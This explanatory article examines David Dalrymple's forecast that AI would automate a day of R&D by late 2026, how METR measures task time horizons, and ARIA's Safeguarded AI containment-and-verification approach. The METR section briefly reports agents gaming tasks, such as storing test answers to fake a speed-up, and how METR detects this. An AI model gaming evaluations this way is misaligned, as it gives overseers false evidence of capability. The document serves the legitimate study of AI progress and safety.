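# David Dalrymple's forecast that AI would automate a full day of research and development by late 2026

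## The forecast and who made it

In an interview with the Guardian in early January 2026, David Dalrymple predicted that by late 2026 AI systems would be able to automate a full day of research and development work, and that AI would then improve even faster. Dalrymple, also known online as davidad, works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. At the time he ran a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded British body that backs risky scientific ideas. In the interview he mainly warned that safety research might not keep up with the technology, and late 2026 was the earliest date he gave in that warning.

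Unlike most predictions about automation, Dalrymple's forecast is at least partly about the work of making AI. If AI systems take over some of that work, the next systems may arrive sooner and take over more of it.

### AI R&D, agents and human working hours

AI R&D is the work of improving AI systems by having ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and judging results. Training is the stage in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. For example, a researcher might suspect one morning that a model learns badly because its training data contain too many duplicates. She could write a program to remove them, train two small models, one with the duplicates and one without, and compare their scores by the end of the day. Nearly all of this happens at a keyboard, so a system that can write and run programs can at least attempt it, whereas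 a day of bench chemistry also requires handling physical materials.

The systems that make such attempts are agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor and a command line. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to decide on the next command, until it judges the task finished or runs out of time or budget. Coding agents were still fairly new when Dalrymple spoke. According to *AI in 2025*, an overview from the research organisation FAR.AI, the agent Devin solved around 14% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made up of real software problems, when it entered private beta in March 2024. By late November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had both reached 74%.

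The "day" in the forecast makes most sense as a day of human work. The non-profit METR, which measures what AI models can do, popularised this way of grading tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, defines a task's difficulty as the time a human expert would take to complete it, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). For example, a specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a particular Python program by using a graphics processor, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper. This counts as an eight-hour task whether an AI agent takes twenty minutes or all night to do it.

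Human time is a better measure of a task's difficulty than an agent's running time, which depends on the hardware, how many copies run at once and how much the user will pay. Human time also puts very different jobs, such as a bug fix and a training experiment, on one scale, and it converts directly into the labour that an employer would otherwise buy.

Longer tasks tend to be harder for agents too, because there are more steps at which they can make a mistake. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never fixes its mistakes would complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their errors, so their success rate may fall less steeply.

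Any claim about task length needs a success rate. In early January 2026, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher, gave the example of a "50% time horizon" of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means METR predicted that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. It does not mean that the model worked unattended for nearly five hours or could be trusted with every five-hour job.

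### The wording of the forecast

Dalrymple's forecast came with no success rate, at least in the form in which it reached the public. Other outlets retold the Guardian's story within days, and they differ on the sentence that matters:

| Outlet | What AI would automate | By when | How firmly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storyboard18 | an entire day of research and development work | late 2026 | "will be capable" |
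| DigiconAsia | a full day's worth of research and development | late 2026 | "could" |
| The Tribune | an entire day's worth of research work | 2026 | "could" |

Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (5 January 2026) gives the fullest of the three accounts. It directly quotes only four words of the forecast, "further acceleration of capabilities", which describe the consequence of the automation. The phrase "entire day" is a reporter's paraphrase. DigiconAsia's *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* (2026) and The Tribune's *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years* also paraphrase that part of the forecast, and The Tribune's version omits the word "development".

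"Will be capable" is a prediction that fails if the capability does not arrive, while "could automate" might mean anything from near certainty to a real possibility. No outlet reported a probability that would clarify which was meant. None named a field of research or explained whether "a day" meant one long task, a day's worth of small ones, or everything a researcher does in a working day.

A second prediction from the same interview was reported much more fully. Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert warns about the safety risks posed by AI* (2026) has the longest direct quotations. In one of them, Dalrymple calls it "not science fiction" to project that within five years machines will do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people. The quotation gives the prediction's scope, deadline and standard of comparison in his own words. The Gleaner left out the research forecast.

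DigiconAsia's summary line describes AI as "risking civilization's control by late 2026, according to ARIA", but the body of the article attributes the forecast to Dalrymple and gives late 2026 as the date for automating a day of research. Nothing in the quotations suggests that he expected people to lose control of civilisation by then, or that ARIA had adopted a forecast of its own.

The accounts still agree that the forecast has two parts. AI would be able to automate a full day of R&D by late 2026, and AI capabilities would improve faster as a result. Storyboard18 links the two by saying that AI would begin to improve itself in mathematics and computer science, the two disciplines on which AI development most directly draws. The Tribune says more plainly that AI would help design better AI systems. This link implies that the automated research must include AI R&D, because automating a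 day of research in, say, soil science would satisfy the first part as worded but do little to bring about the second.

Either part of the forecast could come true without the other. Agents might handle a day's research work while progress stayed at its old pace, because developers also need computing power for their experiments, and an agent that writes code faster does not create more chips. Progress might also speed up for a reason unrelated to automation, such as a surge of spending on data centres. Evidence that AI improved faster in 2026 would therefore not be enough to show that Dalrymple was right about why.

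### Dalrymple, ARIA and the warning

According to his biography in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple is an engineer with a multidisciplinary scientific background who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked as a senior software engineer at Twitter. He then spent five years studying how mathematics could guarantee that an AI system is reliable, and ARIA gave him the means to pursue that work. The agency had been running for about three years by 2026 and, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26*, backs ideas "especially in areas where risk and uncertainty is high". Storyboard18's description of ARIA as focused on protecting infrastructure such as energy networks from AI failures better fits Dalrymple's own programme than the agency as a whole.

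That programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million in funding. Its central technique is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a piece of software meets an exact specification. A proof covers every case the specification describes, while testing covers only the cases somebody tried. Dalrymple has compared unsafe AI to uranium, and the plan is to keep a powerful, untrusted system inside a container, have it produce software or engineering designs together with proofs, and let out only what passes the check. People would still have to trust the specification and the checker, which is a lot to trust, but much less than trusting the AI itself.

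The forecast mattered to this work because of its timing. Dalrymple told the Guardian that "we may not have time to get ahead of it from a safety perspective". He thought economic pressure to build and sell advanced systems meant that the science needed to assume they are reliable would probably not arrive in time, and that the next best course was to control and mitigate the downsides. He described civilisation as "sleepwalking" into the change. The prediction about research put a date on this warning, less than twelve months away, which made it easier to act on than a general statement that things are moving fast. The second half of the prediction added to the warning, because safety researchers cannot plan on the old pace if AI speeds up its own development.

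The forecast leaves little time for Dalrymple's own programme. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he recalled estimating in 2022 that his approach would take 5 to 10 years, and said that it was on course to yield some useful tools at the end of 2027. That is within his original estimate but about a year after the date in the forecast. He said the method would already have had to be ready to help avoid dangerous superintelligence.

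### What Dalrymple said before and after

Dalrymple is not known to have explained the January forecast, given a probability for it or withdrawn it. His closest known explanation came about five weeks before the interview, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025. He said that over the previous 12 months every leading model had been more capable than he expected at that point. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He said he was responding to a trend across the last four or five models, not to a single impressive release. A chart of METR's task-length data accompanied the interview.

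Later in the same conversation, Dalrymple spoke of AI systems becoming able to carry out "increasingly complex and lengthy R&D tasks" on their own. A full day of R&D is a natural next step in that progression, so it seems likely that the forecast was at least partly an extrapolation of METR's curve, with "day" meaning a task that takes a human about a day. This is an inference, since Dalrymple did not make the connection himself.

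Dalrymple had, however, already acted on the belief behind the forecast. Safeguarded AI was about to choose a dedicated team to develop specialised machine-learning capabilities for the programme. He told colleagues that they would more likely than not select nobody, because he now expected many of those capabilities to "come online soon by default" from ordinary commercial development. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not cancel the funding round at once, and they did, close to its application deadline. The cancellation is better evidence of conviction than a remark to a newspaper, but it shows only that Dalrymple expected rapid progress in general, not how much research he thought an agent could do by a given month. He may also have over-corrected, since every model of the past year had surprised him, which gave him good reason to raise his estimates but no very good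 way of knowing how far.

Two written dialogues from January 2026 on the forum LessWrong help explain the forecast's second half. In one of them, *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, and tutor vals discussed recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps to make better AI. Dalrymple wrote that this had been going on "for data since 2024, and is now beginning for algorithms too". By data he meant that models generate training material, which yields better models, which then generate better material. He therefore thought the feedback loop was already under way, rather than due to start in late 2026, which fits the word "further" in the one phrase that the press quoted directly.

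In the other dialogue, *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, Gabriel Alfour asked Dalrymple whether an AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it could improve itself unsupervised, in the sense of raising its scores on existing automated tests. Dalrymple said no, unless this also led to broad improvements in capability.

The dialogues also show that Dalrymple was already much less pessimistic by the month of the Guardian interview than he had been in 2022, when he put the chance of an AI catastrophe somewhere between 70% and 80%. In the dialogue with tutor vals, written the same month as the interview, he put it at 5–8%, which he still called unacceptable, and in the July podcast he put it below 5%. He also argued in the dialogue that more AI self-improvement was now, on balance, desirable, because dangerous capabilities were spreading through openly available models anyway and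 well-behaved AI would be needed to rebuild critical software before attackers got to it. He therefore partly wanted to speed up the self-improvement loop that the newspaper had presented as a hazard.

Dalrymple is optimistic because he thinks that systems trained on the whole of human writing have picked up a workable understanding of what is good, and that further training can strengthen it. Alfour disagreed, and complained that the models regularly lied to him. Dalrymple conceded in July that his evidence came largely from his own conversations with models, and that listeners should not change their minds just because he was convinced. The dispute is about how dangerous fast progress would be, and gives no reason to think that Dalrymple had come to expect slower progress.

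In April 2026 Dalrymple left his post as programme director and, according to a correction attached to Your Undivided Attention's *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself*, started his own alignment initiative. (Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend.) Nora Ammann, who had helped run Safeguarded AI from the start, took over as director. ARIA still lists Dalrymple as a technical advisor.

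He has since come closest to restating the forecast in the July podcast, where he said that automated alignment research, meaning having AI take over the discovery of new alignment techniques, "seems within reach this year". He was talking about only one branch of AI R&D and gave no task length, so the remark neither confirms nor replaces the January forecast. In the same conversation he said transformative capability "on a catastrophic scale" was at least a year away.

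## What would count as a full day of research and development

Judging whether Dalrymple's forecast came true requires deciding how long a day is, how often an agent has to succeed, which research counts, whose models count and when the deadline falls. These choices can greatly change the answer. Cotra wrote in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition.

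### Five open terms

A "day" could mean eight working hours or 24. Eight is the natural choice, since employers count research labour by the working day and a 24-hour task would take a person about three working days. Eight hours is also easier to test. David Rein told AXRP that the hardest machine-learning tasks in METR's collection take engineers roughly eight hours to do decently. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

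How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's times come mostly from skilled contractors who are new to the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who already knew the code would finish sooner, so a task METR rates at eight hours may take a project's own staff much less than a day.

"Automate" is the least precise word in the forecast. Cotra's February post on Planned Obsolescence discussed 19 software tasks from METR's collection that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. It had automated 74% of these day-long tasks if one success is enough, but only 21% if it has to succeed reliably.

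METR's headline figures use a success rate of 50%. This rate is less useful to an employer than it sounds, because trying again does not always help. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries would therefore get it to only about two-thirds. A rate of 80% is closer to what most people mean by automation. The strictest standard is that nobody needs to check the work, but METR does not report even a 99% time horizon, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones. This standard also seems too harsh, because human researchers check each other's code too. A reasonable test is whether AI succeeds at least 50% of the time, with a separate note on whether it also reaches 80%.

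"Research and development" could cover ordinary software, AI research or the whole of science. The forecast's second half points to AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, includes designing better chips in AI R&D but excludes drug discovery and materials science. Most of the measurements are of software work, and ARIA described the METR chart beside Dalrymple's November interview as a graph of "software R&D capabilities". The whole of science would be a far harder test, since METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The gaps are large even within office work. In September 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about two hours on METR's mostly text-based tasks, Rein recalled a figure of only a couple of minutes for tasks that involved clicking around ordinary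 software.

A model can be "able to" do something before it is released. Toner and colleagues found that AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, while METR publishes time horizons only for public models and tells readers not to treat its list as complete. A success by a public model would be enough to confirm the forecast, but if every public model failed, a company might still be using a better one internally. Cost is a smaller problem. Rein said that METR's longer runs cost at least ten times less than paying an expert, and the forecast as reported does not require the automation to be cheap. But an agent would do little to speed up progress if it cost more than the researcher.

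The most generous deadline for "late 2026" is 31 December, and an earlier success also counts. The model must exist by then, but measurements of it can be published later. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, so a result from January 2027 could still determine whether the forecast came true.

### Four readings of the forecast

On the benchmark reading, the forecast passes if AI succeeds at least half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. A published 50% time horizon of eight hours would be enough for a pass, and an 80% time horizon of eight hours would be a stronger one. Dalrymple probably meant something like this, because he put a lot of weight on METR's results in November. The programme thesis that his successor wrote for ARIA in May 2026 also links to METR's time horizons, and to an index of benchmark scores from the research group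 Epoch AI, as evidence that progress had beaten expectations. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* uses the phrase in the same sense when it describes models as completing software tasks that would take professionals "a full day".

Test tasks are much tidier than real work, which is a problem for the benchmark reading. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR says that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's day job.

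On the delegated-work reading, the forecast comes true if researchers in a real group give agents AI R&D tasks that would take a person about eight hours, and the agents finish at least half of them without human intervention and with results the researchers accept. The best evidence would be a company's own records of a sample of assignments, showing the estimated human time for each one and any interventions. Toner and colleagues recommend collecting much of this, but say the public depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

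This reading is closest to Dalrymple's own words, since he spoke in November of AI systems "autonomously executing" long R&D tasks. It also resembles OpenAI's September 2026 target of an automated "research intern", which Jack Clark mentions in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter Import AI.

Company records can mislead because researchers choose what to delegate. Toner and colleagues point out that staff at AI companies know their models well enough to pick tasks that suit the models. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A high success rate on such tasks is little evidence of how well the model would do on the ones he kept for himself. The records may also leave out the work of writing instructions, which Rein thought might become a bottleneck. If an eight-hour assignment takes three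 hours to specify, delegating it saves five hours at most.

On the whole-day reading, AI must do everything a researcher does in a day, including choosing what to work on and judging the results. A fair trial might give an agent a researcher's files, computing budget and access to colleagues on randomly chosen days, with nobody picking its tasks. Senior staff would then compare its work with ordinary human days without knowing which was which, and the agent would pass if they rated its work at least as good half the time. Benchmarks cannot replace such a trial yet. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of none that tested proposing research ideas or setting a research direction.

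Storyboard18's phrase "an entire day" best fits the whole-day reading, but a reporter chose those words, and Dalrymple himself spoke of "tasks", which counts against that reading. The whole-day reading also requires a kind of ability that the other readings mostly don't. Clark thinks AI can already automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate, because some research may require different skills.

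One weakness of the whole-day reading is that a day is a short time to judge a choice of experiment, whose value may become clear only weeks later. This reading is also easy to confuse with much more ambitious milestones. Cotra counts AI R&D as fully automated when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. That date is close to Dalrymple's, but doing one ordinary researcher's work for one ordinary day is far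 less demanding.

The volume reading is the most lenient. Under it, the forecast comes true if the separate pieces of work done by agents add up to at least one researcher's daily output. A company could check this by adding up the hours a person would have needed for each accepted piece, then subtracting the time its staff spent on instructions, checking and repairs. This reading partly fits the phrase "a full day's worth", which DigiconAsia used, and it suits how research is organised. Clark notes that many of the tasks AI researchers do, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person only a few hours each.

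Dalrymple is unlikely to have meant this, however, because AI had probably passed the test before he spoke. At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Counting output can also overstate what the agents achieve, since they may produce a great deal that nobody would have paid a person to make.

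### An invented working day

This example returns to the researcher who suspects that duplicates in the training data are limiting a model's performance. Her day and its hours are invented, but its parts roughly follow six categories of AI research work that Toner and colleagues take from a small study of researchers and engineers.

| Part of the day | Hours | Benchmark | Delegated work | Whole day | Volume |
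| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading last night's results | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing the next experiment | 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coding it | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watching the run | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analysing the data | 1 | If a program can score the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Talking to colleagues | 1 | No | No | Yes | No |

Coding, monitoring and analysis take only five of her eight hours. An eight-hour benchmark task therefore contains more technical work than she does in a day, and she would have to delegate a larger experiment than this one to test the delegated-work reading. Both readings are stricter than the whole-day reading in that respect. They are easier to meet in most other ways, because a person has already decided that duplicates are worth investigating and will decide afterwards whether to believe the result.

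On the volume reading, agents could complete a full day of research and development by doing six hours of separate jobs from her list and two hours of jobs from a colleague's. No agent would need to be able to work on a single task all day.

### Why eight one-hour successes are not one eight-hour success

If a researcher splits her work into eight one-hour tasks, she writes instructions for each and reviews each result, and a mistake in one need not affect the others. In a single eight-hour task, the later work builds on the earlier work. METR therefore counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

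Suppose an agent succeeds at each hour-long task 90% of the time. Given eight separate tasks, it would complete 7.2 on average, which looks like nearly a full day's work. But if the eight tasks are steps in one project, and every step must succeed independently, the agent would finish the project only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). It would need to succeed at about 91.7% of the steps to finish half of such eight-hour projects, and about 97.2% to finish 80% of them.

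But independence is a poor assumption, and the true figure could be far from 43%. If all the failures fell on the same days, perhaps because the agent had misunderstood the assignment, it would complete the chain on 90% of days. If no two failures fell on the same day, it would complete the chain on only 20%, because each of the eight steps would fail on a different 10% of days. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others, which suggests that failures cluster, at least by task.

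The 43% also assumes the agent never repairs a failed step. If it fixes half of its failed steps, each step eventually succeeds 95% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 66% of the time. If it fixes three-quarters of them, the chain succeeds 82% of the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that this works so well for software with clear checks because the agent can write tests, run them and keep correcting its work. A bad decision along the way is therefore usually not critical. On many other types of task, it says, AI systems have somewhat poor judgement and struggle to recognise their own mistakes.

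Both situations could arise in the invented day. If the program that removes duplicates crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again. But if the program runs and deletes rare, useful documents along with the duplicates, there is no error message, both models finish training and the agent reports a wrong conclusion. The 43% may therefore be too low for the coding and too high for a whole day that includes choosing the experiment and interpreting the results.

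### Testing the acceleration

The claim that AI would then improve faster needs a separate test. The first step is to show that AI capabilities are improving faster than they did before AI contributed much. The second is to estimate how much of the extra speed comes from AI's own work rather than more chips or people. Lifland and colleagues report that METR took this approach in its recent estimate for Anthropic, comparing the company's current pace with its historical rate and then guessing AI's share of the difference. The claim holds if AI's share of the speed-up is clearly above zero and has grown since January 2026, because Dalrymple spoke of "further" acceleration.

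Benchmark scores over time are one way to measure the pace. Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how much computing power a developer needs to train a model to a fixed level of error. That amount falls as methods improve. Staff reports of feeling faster are weaker evidence. Rein described a METR trial in which experienced open-source programmers were badly wrong about how much AI had sped them up. On average, it had made them about 20% slower.

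Even if AI clearly passed the test for automation, progress might speed up only modestly. If agents did all the coding, watching and analysis in the invented day instantly and perfectly, the researcher would still have three hours of work to do, so she could fit at most 2.7 days' work into one. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes this limit: the parts of a process that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. The 2.7 figure is a labour uplift, which measures how many times faster researchers get their own work done with AI. Overall acceleration, which measures how many times faster AI itself improves, would be smaller because her extra experiments would also need computing power.

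Workshop participants disagreed about how long such limits would last. Some expected AI to take over the remaining tasks too, with each gain helping to produce the next. Others expected people to stay essential or progress to level off. Rein's rough threshold for concern was a time horizon of 40 hours, five times the day in Dalrymple's forecast. He thought it at least plausible that companies could then delegate weeks of work to AI and speed up progress quite a bit, though he said METR did not really know.

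The accounts of the Guardian interview give a deadline for the automation but none for the acceleration. If AI automated a full day of research and development in late 2026 and progress had not yet sped up, that would be only weak evidence against the predicted acceleration.

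## How the length of tasks AI can do is measured

On the benchmark reading, the forecast is correct if the best model has a time horizon of at least eight hours. METR estimates time horizons indirectly, by timing people on a couple of hundred tasks, running AI models on the same tasks and fitting a curve to the results. The method shows fairly well how fast models are improving, but it is much less precise for determining whether a given model has reached eight hours.

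### Choosing and timing the tasks

METR looks for self-contained tasks that a program can score. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. According to Alexander Barry's March research note for METR (2026), 157 of these tasks come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. Another 66 are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, which METR included to measure models from before 2023 too. The last five are the closest to AI R&D. They come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, and are all rated at eight hours.

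Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues gave examples of tasks of several lengths in METR's original paper, published in March 2025. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The eight-hour example is the graphics-processor task from the first section, where the goal is to make a program run about 30 times faster while still doing everything it did before.

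METR gets these times by hiring professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The original paper used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. People often failed at the longer tasks. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded.

METR uses only people's successful attempts to set a task's length. Kwa explained in a January note for METR (2026) that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. If several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For two people, the geometric mean is the square root of their times multiplied together, so times of two and eight hours give four hours, while the ordinary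 average is five. Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would make METR's task lengths about 25% longer.

Some tasks have no successful human attempt, either because everyone failed or because nobody tried. A researcher estimates the length of these tasks, sometimes with an expert's help.

### Running the models

METR connects each model to a program that gives it tools and passes its commands to a computer. Staff first adjust this set-up using a small, separate group of tasks, so that the model does not fail for trivial reasons. The model then makes six independent attempts at each of the main tasks, with limits on time and on how much text it can process.

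METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail, even on tasks with graded scores. On HCAST tasks, the agent must reach the same target score that METR set for the people who tried them. On RE-Bench tasks, it must match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Passing a RE-Bench task therefore means doing about as well as a skilled person did in a working day, which is harder than producing something that runs.

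Agents sometimes pass a task by cheating. An agent that is supposed to speed up a program might store the answers to the test cases and return them instantly. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts. Several people then review these attempts and correct the scores. They also check that the model did not fail just because it ran out of tokens.

### From passes and fails to a time horizon

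No model succeeds at every task up to a certain length and fails at everything longer. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(β(log₂ t − log₂ h₅₀)))

- p(t) is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t.
- h₅₀ is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
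- log₂ t is the number of times one hour must double to reach t hours. For eight hours it is 3.
- β (beta) is the slope. A larger β means that success falls faster each time the task length doubles.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

If a task is exactly as long as the 50% time horizon, the two logarithms cancel, leaving exp(0) = 1, so the predicted success rate is 1/2 for any slope.

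METR chooses the values of h₅₀ and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most likely. It also gives less weight to similar tasks. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The same curve gives the 80% time horizon. A success rate of 80% requires the exponential term to equal 1/4, which gives:

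h₈₀ = h₅₀ / 2^(1.386/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. Dividing 1.386 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% time horizon is 2.31 halvings below 12 hours, or about 2.4 hours. (METR writes its formula with natural logarithms, which would make β about 0.87 for the same curve.)

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 90% |
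| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 72% |
| 8 hours | 59% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% |

This model can do "a day" of work at a 50% success rate but not at 80%. It would need a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks, assuming the same slope. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours.

The slope in the example is invented but realistic. It makes the 80% time horizon about five times shorter than the 50% one, within the range of four to six times reported in the original paper. The gap can be much wider. Barry's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which also had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, imply an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes.

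As with GPT-5, a 59% success rate would mostly reflect which tasks the model can do, rather than a roughly even chance at each one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If the curve gave the right success rate for every task and each attempt were independent, this would happen only about 60% of the time. Repeated attempts at one task therefore reveal much less than the same number of attempts at different tasks.

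METR measures uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its task families, tasks and attempts and fitting the curve again. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, which is usually wide. In her March post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so a model estimated at well above eight hours could still have a true time horizon below eight. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure for the earlier Opus 4.5, estimated at just under five hours, was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

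### Few long tasks, mostly with estimated times

The forecast depends most on the longest tasks in the suite, which have the weakest data. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the earlier version. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than in the earlier version, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

Barry compared earlier estimates of this kind with the times people later took, and concluded that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length. A task estimated at eight hours might therefore take two hours, or 32. Measured times also vary, and 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three.

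Even if these errors go in both directions, the tasks with the highest estimated lengths will tend to be ones that METR has overestimated, so a strong model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more error to the task lengths, measuring how the time horizons changed, and working backwards to what they would be with no error. His results suggested that the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 should be 25–40% lower, but the method is very uncertain, and he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

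He also tried treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by only 10–15%. Some stayed above eight hours, so those models would still pass on the benchmark reading even if METR had badly overestimated the longest tasks. But the check doesn't correct overestimates of shorter tasks, such as one that METR rates at six hours but that really takes two.

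The choice of tasks can matter as much as their estimated lengths. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so a model could in principle have seen some of them in training. When Barry left out the 34 public tasks, the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and the model no longer passed the eight-hour test. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspected that the model was very good at the kind of optimisation problem in RE-Bench. If so, the higher figure is legitimate, but it still depends heavily on a handful of tasks.

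METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable has the same cause. A model at that level solves most of the tasks in the suite, which leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR began to address this with an update in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

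### The effect of easy tasks on the curve

Long time horizons also depend on how well a model does on very short tasks. Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this only improved its results, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

The logistic curve causes this odd result. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a trivial task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, so the predicted success rate falls below 80% at shorter task lengths and below 50% at longer ones. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. Until March 2026, an error in METR's code flattened the curves further, and correcting it lowered recent 50% time horizons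 by up to 20%.

The 80% time horizon is also less trustworthy because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR cannot fit its upper part separately from its middle. Kwa called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to support one. Jonas Moss (2026) argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% time horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, although he thought METR's analysis was broadly right.

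A simpler test of reliability is to count how many of the day-long tasks a model solves nearly every time, as Cotra did for Opus 4.6. This avoids the curve but leaves only about 20 tasks, and the lengths of most of them are estimates.

### Whose eight hours

METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and they can take much longer than people who know it. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If the same ratio held for a task that takes a newcomer eight hours, someone who knew the project could finish it in between 27 minutes and an hour and 36 minutes. The ratio is probably smaller for METR's usual tasks, which need little background knowledge. But it matters on the delegated-work reading, because researchers at an AI company mostly delegate work on projects they already know. AI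 agents' results on the fixes were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

The original paper rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited, the problem was new or the environment changed while the agent worked. Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Messiness may therefore delay when agents can do a day's real work without slowing their improvement. But even the messier tasks in this comparison were scored automatically. Kwa pointed out that AI companies can train models on anything a program can grade, so it is hard to build an automatically scored test that doesn't overstate how well models do on other work.

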